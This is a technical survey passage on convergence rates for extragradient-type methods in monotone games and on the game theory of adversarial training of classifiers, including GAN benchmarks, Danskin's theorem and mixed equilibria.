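On **strongly monotone problems**, descent-ascent, extragradient and the optimistic method all converge linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. Each step of descent-ascent multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L². This factor is smallest at η = μ/L², where it equals 1 − 1/κ². The factor is exact for the game (μ/2)x² + cxy − (μ/2)y², so no fixed step size does better there. Mokhtari and colleagues prove that extragradient and the optimistic method need only about κ log(1/ε) steps to reach error ε. For the optimistic method with η = 1/(4L), Gidel and colleagues give an explicit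 factor of 1 − 1/(4κ). With κ = 100, these factors guarantee a millionfold reduction in squared distance after about 138,000 steps of descent-ascent or 5,500 steps of the optimistic method.

With a Tikhonov penalty of strength β, κ is about L/β, so a weaker penalty reduces the bias but slows convergence. Cai and colleagues note that setting β in proportion to the target error ε gives about log(1/ε)/ε steps. The developer then has to choose β based on the planned length of the run, and the guarantee applies only at the end of the run. If the penalty shrinks gradually instead, the known guarantee weakens to a rate of about T^(−1/4) after T steps.

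**Monotone problems.** Without strong monotonicity, the average of the iterates converges faster than the last iterate. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* proves a 1/√T rate for the last iterate of extragradient and shows that this rate is tight for methods that repeat the same linear update at every step. The upper bound assumes that the Jacobian of F, as well as F itself, is Lipschitz. *Extragradient Method* (2021) proves the same rate for the norm of F without that assumption, and *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves the rate for both methods on any convex constraint set.

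A game with one strong and one weak coupling shows where the slow rate comes from. Let f = x₁y₁ + 0.01x₂y₂, and start with x₂ = 1 and the other variables at 0. The strong coupling makes L = 1, which limits the step size, but all the error is in x₂ and y₂, the weakly coupled pair. After 10,000 extragradient steps with η = 0.5, the point has circled the solution about eight times, and its distance from the solution has fallen only from 1 to 0.88. At that point |F| is 0.0088, which is small only because the coupling is weak. Averaging the points gives an |F| of at most 0.0004, because the circling largely cancels out.

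Anchoring achieves a similar gain without averaging. Yoon and Ryu prove that, with a slowly decreasing step size, the squared length of F at the last iterate is at most 27L²|z₀ − z*|²/((k + 1)(k + 2)). In the example, this puts |F| below 0.00053 and the distance below 0.053 after 10,000 steps. Rudomanov and colleagues explain that anchored methods follow the regularised solution z_β while β shrinks like L/k, and that the bound on |F(z_β)| shrinks with β. *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2021) notes that an earlier method came close to this rate but needed nested loops.

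Yoon and Ryu also prove that no deterministic method that moves along combinations of past gradients can improve on this order. Anchoring is therefore optimal for the length of F in the worst case, just as averaged extragradient is for the duality gap. But a particular game may be easier than the worst case, and on xy plain extragradient is eventually much faster.

For games with linear payoffs, Cai and colleagues start from any learning method whose average iterate converges and construct a new method whose last iterate converges. Each player plays the running average of the strategies that the original method would have chosen, and because payoffs are linear, the player can compute the feedback that the original method needs. In two-player zero-sum games with at most d actions per player, this gives a duality gap of order log(d)/T at every step T. The construction applies when strategies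 are probabilities over actions, but not when they are the weights of a network, because payoffs are not linear in the weights.

### When L is unknown or infinite

Standard theory requires a step size η < 1/L for extragradient and η < 1/(2L) for the optimistic method, as Greenberg and Loizou (2026) recall in *Extragradient and Past Extragradient Methods for (L₀, L₁)-Lipschitz Variational Inequalities*. Developers rarely know L, and a cautious overestimate slows training.

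Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, set the step size from the observed behaviour of F instead. Their method needs neither L nor the size of the permitted set, and its last iterate converges at rate o(1/√T), which is faster than 1/√T as T grows. This is compatible with the 1/√T lower bound because that bound allows a different worst game for each T (in the example above, one with a weak coupling of about 1/√T), while the o(1/√T) rate describes one fixed game as T grows. Two further versions handle operators that are only locally Lipschitz. They shorten a step until it passes a test, which provably fails only finitely many times over the whole run.

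Other work replaces the constant L with a bound that grows with F, allowing the Jacobian to be as large as L₀ + L₁|F(z)|. The function eˣ satisfies this with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1, although its slope has no global Lipschitz constant. Greenberg and Loizou use extragradient steps proportional to 1/(L₀ + L₁|F(z)|), which are short where F is large. They prove a 1/T rate for the restricted gap of the average iterate, including on constrained sets, and linear convergence under strong monotonicity. A line search handles unknown L₀ and L₁. They leave the rate of the last iterate open.

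Rudomanov and colleagues determine the cost of such problems on the whole space almost exactly. If a solution lies within distance R of the start, finding a point with |F| ≤ ε takes on the order of

1 + L₀R/ε + (L₁R)^(6/5)

evaluations, and no method, even a randomised one, can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The last term is the cost of crossing a region where F may be exponentially large. With L₁R = 10, F can be about 22,000 times L₀/L₁ at the start, yet the last term is only about 16. On a bounded set, however, L₀, L₁ and the diameter are not enough for any uniform bound, because F can be arbitrarily large at the solution itself.

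### Noise and the choice of samples

These rates assume exact values of F. In practice, training estimates F from a random sample of the data, and the estimate is right only on average. Extragradient evaluates F twice per step, and whether it converges can depend on whether the second evaluation uses the same sample as the first or a new one.

Suppose that half of the samples give the game 2xy and the other half give 0, so that the average is xy, and let η = 0.25. With independent samples, there are three cases:

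- If the update draws 0, the point stays where it is.
- If both evaluations draw 2xy, the result is an ordinary extragradient step, which multiplies the squared distance by 0.8125.
- If the trial step draws 0 and the update draws 2xy, the trial step goes nowhere. What remains is a plain descent-ascent step, which multiplies the squared distance by 1.25.

The last two cases are equally likely, and 0.8125 × 1.25 = 1.016, so over a long run the point drifts away from the solution. A different fixed step size η would not help, because the product is 1 + 64η⁶, which is always greater than 1. If both evaluations use the same sample, the mismatch cannot occur. Half of the steps then multiply the squared distance by 0.8125, and the rest leave it unchanged.

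Mishchenko and colleagues recommend reusing the same sample within a step because such a step approximates a proximal step on the sampled game, whereas a step with two different samples need not approximate a proximal step on any game. They tested several methods on random bilinear games of dimension 200. When the noise did not vanish at the solution, every method diverged except the same-sample one.

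Their guarantee assumes that every sampled game is monotone, and the advantage can reverse when some are not. Yoon and Loizou (2026) construct a family of such examples in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*. In one, half the samples give x² + xy − y² and half give −x² + xy + y², which again average to xy. The second game is not monotone, and Alomar and Chavdarova saw extragradient diverge on it. With η = 0.1, same-sample steps multiply the squared distance to the solution by 0.69 or 1.53 with equal probability. The product is 1.06, so the point drifts away from the solution. Independent samples give four equally likely factors whose product is 0.81, so the point drifts towards the solution.

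Neither rule is guaranteed to reach a solution in general. Yoon and Loizou prove that same-sample extragradient can converge to a point that is not a solution, even on a bounded set, if the sampled operators have no common Lipschitz constant. With independent samples, the last iterate converges if the trial and update steps have different sizes, but the same-sample method can still diverge with such step sizes. The same-sample guarantee also assumes that a minibatch defines a monotone game, which is generally not true for neural networks.

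Even when the method is stable, noise limits its accuracy. With a strongly convex penalty of curvature μ, Mishchenko and colleagues bound the expected squared distance after t same-sample steps by

(1 − 2ημ/3)ᵗ|z₀ − z*|² + 3ησ²/μ,

where σ² bounds the variance of the estimate at the solution. The first term vanishes as t grows, but the second does not. With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the second term is 0.06, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.24. A step ten times smaller cuts this term to 0.006, but the first term then takes about ten times as many steps to shrink.

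Shrinking the step size over time removes the floor but slows convergence. In *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, Kim and Alacaoglu (2026) analyse an anchored method that evaluates one sample per step. After t steps, the expected error of its last iterate falls like t^(−1/4), measured by either the natural residual or the restricted gap, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many steps. The best earlier rate for constrained problems without a preset run length was t^(−1/5). With variance reduction, they reach t^(−1/2), so halving the error takes only about four times as many steps, but this requires two evaluations per step and stronger assumptions on the noise.

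### Extragradient in GAN training

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were an early large-scale test of these methods. A GAN trains a generator to produce images against a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Gidel and colleagues added extrapolation (the trial step) and averaging to Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and trained GANs on the small photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset. They used two set-ups:

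- **WGAN:** a zero-sum game that keeps the discriminator's weights within fixed limits.
- **WGAN-GP:** a larger network with a penalty on the discriminator's gradients. The penalty enters only the discriminator's loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Each method was run five times, with 500,000 generator updates per run, after an extensive search over its settings. The table gives the mean of the best inception scores, which are higher when the images are more recognisable and varied.

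| Optimiser | WGAN, no averaging | WGAN, uniform average | WGAN-GP, no averaging | WGAN-GP, uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous updates | 6.05 | 5.85 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Adam, five discriminator updates per generator update | 5.45 | 5.72 | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| Adam with extragradient | 6.38 | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 |
| Adam with extragradient, reusing past gradients | 5.98 | 6.07 | 7.84 | 8.01 |
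| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 5.80 | 7.98 | 8.18 |

Extragradient beat both Adam baselines in each set-up. With averaging, it scored 8.47 on WGAN-GP, above the previous best of 8.2. Averaging was less reliable on WGAN, where it did not improve extragradient's score and lowered simultaneous Adam's. Without averaging, the two methods that need only one new gradient per update came close to extragradient or slightly beat it on WGAN-GP, but fell below simultaneous Adam on WGAN.

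These scores are evidence that the updates help in practice, but they do not show that training reached an equilibrium. The games are not monotone, Gidel and colleagues give no convergence proof for the Adam versions, and an inception score measures image quality rather than the duality gap. Mishchenko and colleagues later found that pure extragradient did not perform especially well on larger image datasets, so they also combined it with Adam. Their same-sample version could train faster per pass through the data, but the extra gradient evaluation in each step reduced the advantage.

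## Is adversarial training of a linear classifier well-posed?

Like GAN training, adversarial training is not a monotone game, even when the model has only one parameter. The robust classifier can still be unique, but whether training reaches it depends on how much the model changes between attacks.

Take one training example with input x and label +1, a classifier with a single weight w, and an attacker who adds δ to the input, with |δ| ≤ ε. (From here on x is data. The minimiser chooses w and the maximiser chooses δ.) The logistic loss is

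f(w, δ) = log(1 + exp(−w(x + δ))),

which is small when the score w(x + δ) is large and positive. It is a convex stand-in for the error rate.

### The game is not monotone

Let p = 1/(1 + exp(w(x + δ))), the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label. The second derivatives of the loss are p(1 − p)(x + δ)² in w and p(1 − p)w² in δ. Neither is negative, so the loss is convex in each variable, but monotonicity requires it to be concave in δ.

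At w = 1, x = 1 and δ = 0, p(1 − p) is 0.197, and the symmetric part of the Jacobian has 0.197 and −0.197 on its diagonal. A penalty (λ/2)w² raises the first entry to 0.197 + λ and leaves the second unchanged. With many features, the attacker's block becomes −p(1 − p)wwᵀ, which has a negative eigenvalue whenever w is nonzero. The standard game is therefore not monotone even for this classifier, although Kimiaei and colleagues describe the operator of robust adversarial learning as typically monotone.

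### The robust classifier is still unique

The attacker wants the score to be as low as possible, so the best attack is δ = −ε when w is positive and δ = ε when w is negative. Substituting it leaves a problem with only one player:

minimise over w: log(1 + exp(−wx + ε|w|)).

This robust loss is convex in w because the original loss is convex in w for each fixed δ, and a pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex. This holds whatever the shape of the loss in δ, so the curvature that makes the game non-monotone does not affect convexity in w.

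Convexity alone does not make the problem well-posed. With ε = 1, the solutions depend on x as follows:

| x | Minimisers with λ = 0 | Minimiser with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | w = 0 | w = 0 |
| 1 | every w ≥ 0 | w = 0 |
| 1.5 | none; the loss falls towards 0 as w grows | w ≈ 1.57 |

Adding (λ/2)w² makes the robust loss strongly convex, so every row has exactly one minimiser. The minimiser is also stable. Moving x from 1 to 1.01 moves it from 0 to only about 0.05. Without the penalty, data like the last row have no finite minimiser, so the weights can converge only in direction. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) applies subgradient descent to the unpenalised loss, so it defines a robust max-margin direction.

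*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) covers the general case. When the attacker's change to the input is limited in some norm, the term ε|w| becomes ε times the dual norm of w. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and including this sum in the loss tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

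The kink in this term slows ordinary gradient training, leaving an error of order 1/√k after k steps. Ribeiro and colleagues move the kink into a constraint by replacing ε|w| with a new variable t and requiring t ≥ ε|w|. The objective is then smooth, and projected gradient descent has an error of order 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum. They also built a solver for adversarially trained linear regression. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, it finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day.

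### Danskin's theorem and the nested loop

The worst attack on a neural network has no closed form, so Mądry and colleagues train with a nested loop. The inner loop searches for a strong attack on each example by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and projects back onto the permitted set. The outer loop then takes one gradient step on the weights, treating the attacked inputs as ordinary training data.

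The gradient in the outer loop ignores the fact that the best attack changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem is the justification for leaving this out. Let φ(w) be the maximum of f(w, δ) over a closed and bounded set of attacks, and suppose that the gradient of f in w exists and is continuous. Then the slope of φ in a direction h is

φ′(w; h) = max of h·∇_w f(w, δ*) over all worst attacks δ* at w.

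If there is only one worst attack δ*, φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇_w f(w, δ*), which is what the outer loop computes. If f is convex in w, the set of subgradients of φ is the convex hull of the gradients at all the worst attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses this form.

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary, that stepping against the gradient at any worst attack lowers the robust loss unless that gradient is zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The corollary also fails at w = 0 in the example with x = 0.5, ε = 1 and λ = 0.1. The classifier's output does not depend on its input there, so every δ is a worst attack, and the gradients range from −0.75 (at δ = 1) to 0.25 (at δ = −1). If the inner loop returns δ = 1, the outer loop increases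 w, which raises the robust loss however small the step, because w = 0 is the minimum.

The last step of the corollary's proof is mistaken. The loss rises along the gradient, but it does not follow that the loss falls in the opposite direction, because at a kink it can rise in both directions. In the example, the loss rises at a rate of 0.25 moving right from zero and 0.75 moving left.

For a linear classifier this does little damage, because the gradient at a worst attack is a subgradient of a convex function, and a short enough step against a subgradient brings w closer to the minimiser even when it raises the loss. With a fixed step size of 0.1, w ends up moving back and forth across zero, staying within about 0.08 of it. It converges if the step size shrinks suitably. Latorre and colleagues propose stepping in a true descent direction instead. With their method, robustness on the CIFAR10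 images rose faster early in training and was more stable. Standard PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, a result they say current theory cannot explain.

Danskin's theorem also shows that a saddle point exists for logistic loss on any data set if λ > 0. Zero is a subgradient at the minimiser w*. All worst attacks on an example give the same score, so the gradient is linear in the attack over this set, and the gradients at the worst attacks already form a convex set. One of those attacks must therefore give a gradient of zero. Since the loss is convex in w, w* is a best response to that attack, and the pair is a saddle point. The order of play therefore doesn't matter, even though the game is not convex-concave.

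### Best responses that never settle

With x = 0.5, ε = 1 and λ = 0.1, the saddle point is w = 0, δ = −0.5. The attack moves the input to 0, where it carries no information about the label, so the classifier's best response is w = 0. Every attack then gives the same loss, so the attacker has no reason to change δ. The value is log 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss from assigning each label probability 1/2. The solution is robust but useless as a classifier, because an attacker with this budget can always remove the input's information about the label.

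Now suppose each player in turn switches to a best response:

1. Against any positive w, the attacker plays δ = −1. The input becomes −0.5.
2. Retrained on that input, the classifier moves to w ≈ −1.57.
3. The attacker switches to δ = 1, and the input becomes 1.5.
4. The retrained classifier moves to w ≈ 1.48, and the cycle starts again.

The weight alternates between these two values forever. The robust loss, including the penalty, is 1.24 at w = 1.48 and 2.56 at w = −1.57, so stopping at either gives a worse classifier than w = 0. With x = 1.5, the same procedure would converge almost immediately because the attacker could no longer push the input across zero.

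The equilibrium in the first example is not inherently out of reach. Its operator is F = (λw − p(x + δ), pw), and multiplying F by the displacement from the saddle point gives

w(λw − p(x + δ)) + pw(δ + x) = λw².

The terms with p cancel, and what remains is never negative. So this non-monotone game satisfies the Minty condition, and extragradient with a small enough step size converges to the saddle point. Plain simultaneous descent-ascent also converges if it starts nearby. Averaged over a full turn of the spiral, each step multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by about 1 − 0.1η + 0.25η², which is below 1 for η < 0.4. Both methods update δ gradually from its previous value, whereas adversarial training usually searches for a new worst attack at each step.

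### The same failure with many features

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best responses can fail in this way for a broad family of data distributions. The classifier is linear, with hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x) and a penalty (λ/2)|w|². The label y is +1 or −1. Given the label, the features are independent and feature i has mean yμᵢ, but each feature can otherwise follow any distribution. The attacker may shift every feature of every example by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, so the attacker can move its mean to zero or past it.

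They construct an equilibrium directly. The attacker shifts each robust feature by ε towards the wrong class and each non-robust feature by its mean, so that the non-robust features no longer favour either class on average. The best classifier on this shifted data gives the non-robust features zero weight. Changing the attack on a feature with zero weight doesn't increase the loss, so neither player gains by deviating. The attack δ = −0.5 in the one-weight example has the same form.

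Every equilibrium has the same classifier. Suppose (δ₁, w₁) and (δ₂, w₂) are both equilibria. In a zero-sum game the players can swap halves, so w₁ and w₂ are both best responses to δ₁. The penalty allows only one best response to a fixed attack, and therefore w₁ = w₂. The attack itself need not be unique: an example that stays far on the correct side of the boundary has zero hinge loss whatever the attacker does to it. Only the classifier half of the solution is thus well defined, but it is the half that a developer deploys. (In a related game where pointless attacks cost the attacker something, deterministic players can have no equilibrium, which is one reason to study randomised classifiers.)

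When the attacker and the classifier alternate best responses, the weight on a non-robust feature can never keep the same non-zero sign for two rounds. If the weight is positive, the worst attack shifts the feature by ε against the label, which reverses its correlation with the label. Retraining then makes the weight zero or negative, and the next attack reverses the correlation again.

This alone does not rule out convergence, since the weights could shrink to zero as they alternate. Balcan and colleagues rule out that possibility for data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weakly informative non-robust features. If p is below a threshold that depends on λ and on the means and variances of the features, a fixed share of the squared weight stays on the non-robust features in every round. The total weight also has a positive lower bound, so the sequence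 cannot converge. The condition on p is easiest to meet with many non-robust features and a strong enough penalty.

Their experiments compared alternating training with minimising the closed-form robust loss on two tasks. The first used synthetic data with one robust feature that is right 70% of the time and about 2,000 others with mean 0.01, and the attack budget was 0.02. The second was to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST data set. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right under every permitted attack.

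| Test | Alternating training | Closed-form loss |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, accuracy without attack | 100% | 70% |
| Synthetic, robust accuracy | 0% | 70% |
| MNIST, ε = 64/255, robust accuracy after 10 rounds | about 20% | about 80% |
| MNIST, ε = 96/255, robust accuracy | 0% | about 50% |
| MNIST, ε = 128/255, robust accuracy | 0% | 0% |

On the synthetic data, the model from alternating training has the higher ordinary accuracy but fails on every example under attack. The weights fluctuated from round to round under alternating training and were steadier with the closed-form loss. Because λ was only 0.01, the threshold on p is negative, so the synthetic settings do not meet the theorem's condition. The failure therefore also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover.

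On MNIST, each round had five gradient steps on the weights. When Balcan and colleagues used only one, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. With two steps, alternating training's robust accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and with three it fell by almost 20. They call the result surprising, but Danskin's theorem may explain it. The first gradient after a new attack is a subgradient of the robust loss, so with one step per round the two methods do essentially the same thing. Later steps in the round still use that attack, which was the worst case for the old weights. More steps per round bring the weights closer to an exact best response to that attack, and so bring training closer to the cycle.

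### Replacing the hard budget with a penalty

One way to restore monotonicity is to change what the attacker pays. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, drop the hard limit on δ and charge the attacker for the size of the perturbation. In the one-weight example the objective becomes

log(1 + exp(−w(x + δ))) + (λ/2)w² − (γ/2)δ².

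The second derivative in δ is now p(1 − p)w² − γ. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, limiting the weight to |w| ≤ W keeps this derivative at most W²/4 − γ. If γ > W²/4, the game is convex-concave, and if λ > 0 as well, it is strongly monotone with constant μ at least the smaller of λ and γ − W²/4. The game then has exactly one solution, with a unique weight and a unique attack, and descent-ascent with a small enough step size converges to it.

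However, the solution belongs to a different game. The table shows it for x = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, together with the logistic loss that an attacker with the original budget of 1 could still cause:

| Attacker's limit | W | Solution w | Solution δ | Worst loss for \|δ\| ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard budget, ε = 1 | – | 0 | −0.50 | 0.69 |
| γ = 0.3 | 1 | 0.27 | −0.45 | 0.76 |
| γ = 1.5 | 2 | 0.96 | −0.29 | 0.96 |
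| γ = 3 | 3 | 1.30 | −0.17 | 1.07 |

A larger γ keeps the game monotone for larger weights, but it also penalizes perturbations more heavily, so the classifier trains against weaker attacks. With a small γ, the solution is close to the original robust one, but the weights must stay small to keep the game monotone.

Strong monotonicity does not guarantee that alternating best responses converge, either. With γ = 1.5, each round near the solution multiplies the players' distance from it by about 1.12, so they move away. With γ = 3, the factor is about 0.26 and they converge. The algorithm of Sinha and colleagues avoids the problem by taking one gradient step on the weights after each approximate attack.

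The general condition has the same form as γ > W²/4. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is Lipschitz with constant L and the perturbation cost has curvature at least 1, the penalised attack problem is strongly concave for every γ > L. If the loss is also convex in the weights, training becomes a stochastic monotone variational inequality, which known methods solve at a rate of 1/√T.

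The penalty corresponds to a limit ρ on the average cost of perturbations across the data distribution, so an attacker may perturb some examples more than others. For any γ ≥ 0, the worst average loss under this limit is at most γρ plus the average penalised worst loss. This bound certifies a trained model even if training did not reach the optimum, as long as the attack search solves the penalised problem, which strong concavity makes feasible. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the computed attacks.

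### What changes for deep networks

For a deep network, the loss is not convex in the weights even with δ fixed, so the maximum over attacks is not convex either, and the uniqueness argument fails. Adding the penalty (λ/2)|w|² does not guarantee uniqueness, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes neither the network's function nor the penalty. If the two units differ in a minimiser, swapping them gives another minimiser with different weights.

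Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst attack is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, whose output has kinks. With smooth activations and γ > L, the attack problem stays strongly concave, but the theorem for the weights guarantees only an approximate stationary point. The rate is 1/√T, plus an error that depends on how accurately the inner loop solves the attack problem.

In a test on MNIST with a smooth convolutional network, the penalised attack problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images at the chosen γ. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, similar to other adversarial methods. The model matched or beat models trained with those methods against imperceptible perturbations but did worse against large ones. Defending against larger perturbations requires a smaller γ, and once γ falls below L, this method is a heuristic too.

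An inexact attack search can also make the outer loop update the weights in the wrong direction. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends Danskin's theorem to losses with kinks and warns that a suboptimal attack may give a useless training direction. In the one-weight example with λ = 0.1, the worst attack at w = 1 is δ = −1, which gives a gradient of 0.41 and correctly pushes w down towards zero. An attack that stops at δ = −0.2 gives a gradient of −0.03, which pushes w up. One that stops near δ = −0.275 gives a gradient of zero, and training stalls at a classifier that is not robust.

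Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not meet the assumptions of Danskin's theorem, because the networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only local maxima. They argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over a smaller set of attacks, so the gradient still improves the model against attacks in that set. How much this protects against other attacks depends on how strong the local maximum is. On CIFAR10, their wide network trained on one-step attacks classified 95.1% of images correctly under such attacks and 0.0% under PGD. Training with seven-step PGD gave 50.0% accuracy against the same attack and 45.8% against a 20-step version.

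The loss on attacked training examples fell steadily during these runs, which Mądry and colleagues take as evidence that training solves the min-max problem. A falling loss shows progress against the attacks the inner loop finds, but the loss could also fall toward a stationary point that is not a global minimum. It is also weak evidence of robustness on new data. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) connects the non-convergence result of Balcan and colleagues to robust overfitting, in which robustness on test data declines as training continues.

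## Do randomised classifiers and attacks restore an equilibrium?

With deep networks, there may be no saddle point for training to reach. The standard remedy in game theory is to let each player choose a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over its options, and to score the players by the expected loss.

In the matching game (x − y)² on [0, 1], suppose the maximiser plays 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The expected loss is then x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2, which has its minimum of 1/4 at x = 1/2. Against x = 1/2, no y gives more than 1/4. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a saddle point, and its value equals the min-max value without randomisation. Randomising raises the max-min value from 0 to 1/4. The minimiser doesn't need to randomise because the loss is convex in x.

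The same idea works for any loss. Suppose the developer uses classifier i with probability pᵢ, the attacker uses attack j with probability qⱼ, and ℓᵢⱼ is the loss when they meet. The expected loss is

Σᵢⱼ pᵢ ℓᵢⱼ qⱼ.

The expected loss is linear in each of p and q when the other is fixed. A linear function is both convex and concave, so the mixed game is convex-concave whatever the shape of the original loss. If both players have finitely many options, von Neumann's theorem guarantees a saddle point.

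*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which both the attacker and the developer need to randomise. Half of the examples have label −1 and are at 0. The rest have label +1, with half of them at −1 and half at 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The developer has two classifiers: f₁ answers +1 only below −1/2, and f₂ answers +1 only above 1/2. Either classifier, used alone, gets every example wrong under attack.

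If the developer tosses a coin to choose between f₁ and f₂, the error falls to 3/4. The attacker can still move the +1 examples to 0, where both classifiers are wrong, but moving a −1 example left makes only f₁ misclassify it, and moving it right makes only f₂ misclassify it. If the attacker always moved the −1 examples right, the developer could switch to f₁ and cut the error to 1/2. So the attacker also tosses a coin to choose between left and right, and then neither player can gain by changing strategy.

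Linearity makes the game monotone but does not by itself guarantee a unique equilibrium. The product (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) is zero for every pair of mixed strategies, as in the game xy. If the developer's list contained a second copy of f₁, such as the same network with two hidden units swapped, any split of f₁'s equilibrium probability between the two copies would also be an equilibrium.

The game is also much larger. A mixed strategy over networks is a distribution over all settings of the weights, which is infinite-dimensional. Even if each of 100 weights could take only ten values, the distribution would have to assign probabilities to 10¹⁰⁰ settings.

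### When deterministic players have an equilibrium

Whether the players need to randomise depends on how attacks are penalised and which classifiers the developer may choose. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that one version of the game has no deterministic equilibrium. In this version, the classifier assigns one of two labels, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The attacker may move each input by up to ε, but incurs a penalty of λ times either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved, with λ between 0 and 1.

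Because the penalty applies to the share of inputs moved, the best attack moves only correctly classified inputs within ε of the decision boundary, and pushes them across it. The strip just inside the positive region then contains no positive examples, only some negative examples pushed over from the other side. The best classifier for the attacked data therefore relabels the strip as negative. The old attack is then no longer the best one, so no deterministic classifier and attack form a stable pair.

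Pinot and colleagues show that the result fails without the penalty, using two bell-shaped classes on a line. In their example, the attacker shifts every point towards the boundary, including points that cannot cross it, and the best boundary stays where it was. They call the resulting equilibrium trivial because it needs an attacker who is indifferent to wasted effort.

The equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues found for linear classifiers relies on the same indifference. In that equilibrium, the attacker shifts features to which the classifier gives zero weight. If the attacker were penalised at all for those shifts, it would stop making them, and the classifier would start using the features again. The two results therefore concern different attackers and do not conflict.

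A penalty on the attacker destroys the equilibrium here because the 0–1 loss jumps at the boundary, and no λ below 1 makes the attacker's problem concave. The penalty of Sinha and colleagues made the one-weight game strongly monotone, but their loss is smooth.

With a hard budget and no penalty, the developer does not need to randomise if it can choose any decision region. Pydi and Jog (2022) prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the two-label game with 0–1 loss then has an exact equilibrium with a deterministic classifier. To see why randomising the classifier cannot help, let f(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier answers +1. The attacker can find a permitted x′ with f(x′) > t exactly when it can make the deterministic rule "answer +1 if f(x) > t" answer +1. The worst-case error of f is therefore the average of these rules' worst-case errors over t from 0 to 1,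 so at least one of the rules is at least as robust as f.

In the example with f₁ and f₂, the coin-toss classifier outputs +1 with probability 1/2 outside the middle interval and never inside it. Thresholds below 1/2 give a rule with worst-case error 1, and thresholds above 1/2 give the rule "always answer −1", with error 1/2. These errors average to the 3/4 found above. Randomising helped only because the constant rule was not on the developer's list. The threshold argument also fails when attacks carry a penalty, because the attacker then weighs the size of f(x′) against the penalty for reaching x′.

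### Zero duality gap for mixed strategies

Developers can choose only the decision regions that their networks can produce. Meunier and colleagues cover this case by having the developer choose a distribution over a set Θ of classifier parameters. The attacker chooses a new data distribution by moving each input by at most ε without changing its label, and may split an input's probability among several destinations. The set of distributions available to the attacker is convex and, in the appropriate sense, compact.

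Their theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and some bound M and is upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that it can jump up but not down at a limit point. Under these assumptions, the min-max and max-min values of the mixed game are equal. An optimal attack exists, and for every δ > 0 some mixture of classifiers comes within δ of the optimal risk, so an approximate equilibrium exists.

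An exact equilibrium also requires an optimal mixture. One exists if Θ is finite, or if Θ is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters. The 0–1 loss is usually not lower semicontinuous when a score of exactly zero counts as an error, because a sequence of correct classifiers can converge to one whose score is zero. For networks with continuous weights and 0–1 loss, the theorem therefore guarantees only approximate equilibria.

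The equality also shows how much randomising the classifier can lower the worst-case risk. When the attacker moves first, the classifier is chosen with the attack already known, and some single classifier does as well against that attack as the best mixture. The max-min value is therefore the same whether or not the classifier may randomise, so the reduction in worst-case risk equals the duality gap of the game with deterministic classifiers. With f₁ and f₂, this gap is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

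If Θ and the loss are both convex, this gap is zero, because the average of the parameters does at least as well as the mixture. This agrees with the saddle point found for logistic loss in the linear case. Meunier and colleagues caution that no convex loss is a good substitute for the 0–1 loss under attack, which narrows the scope of the convex result.

### What uniqueness means for the best robust classifier

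An adversarial Bayes classifier is one that minimises the 0–1 error under attack when every decision region is allowed. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) notes that its definition needs care, because enlarging a region by all permitted attacks can cause measurability problems. For the standard attack with a budget ε, such a classifier always exists.

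Pydi and Jog express the lowest worst-case error using optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. The attacker pairs examples with opposite labels that are at most 2ε apart and moves both to their midpoint, where no classifier can tell them apart. If the labels are equally common, the lowest worst-case error is half the largest share of each class that can be paired this way.

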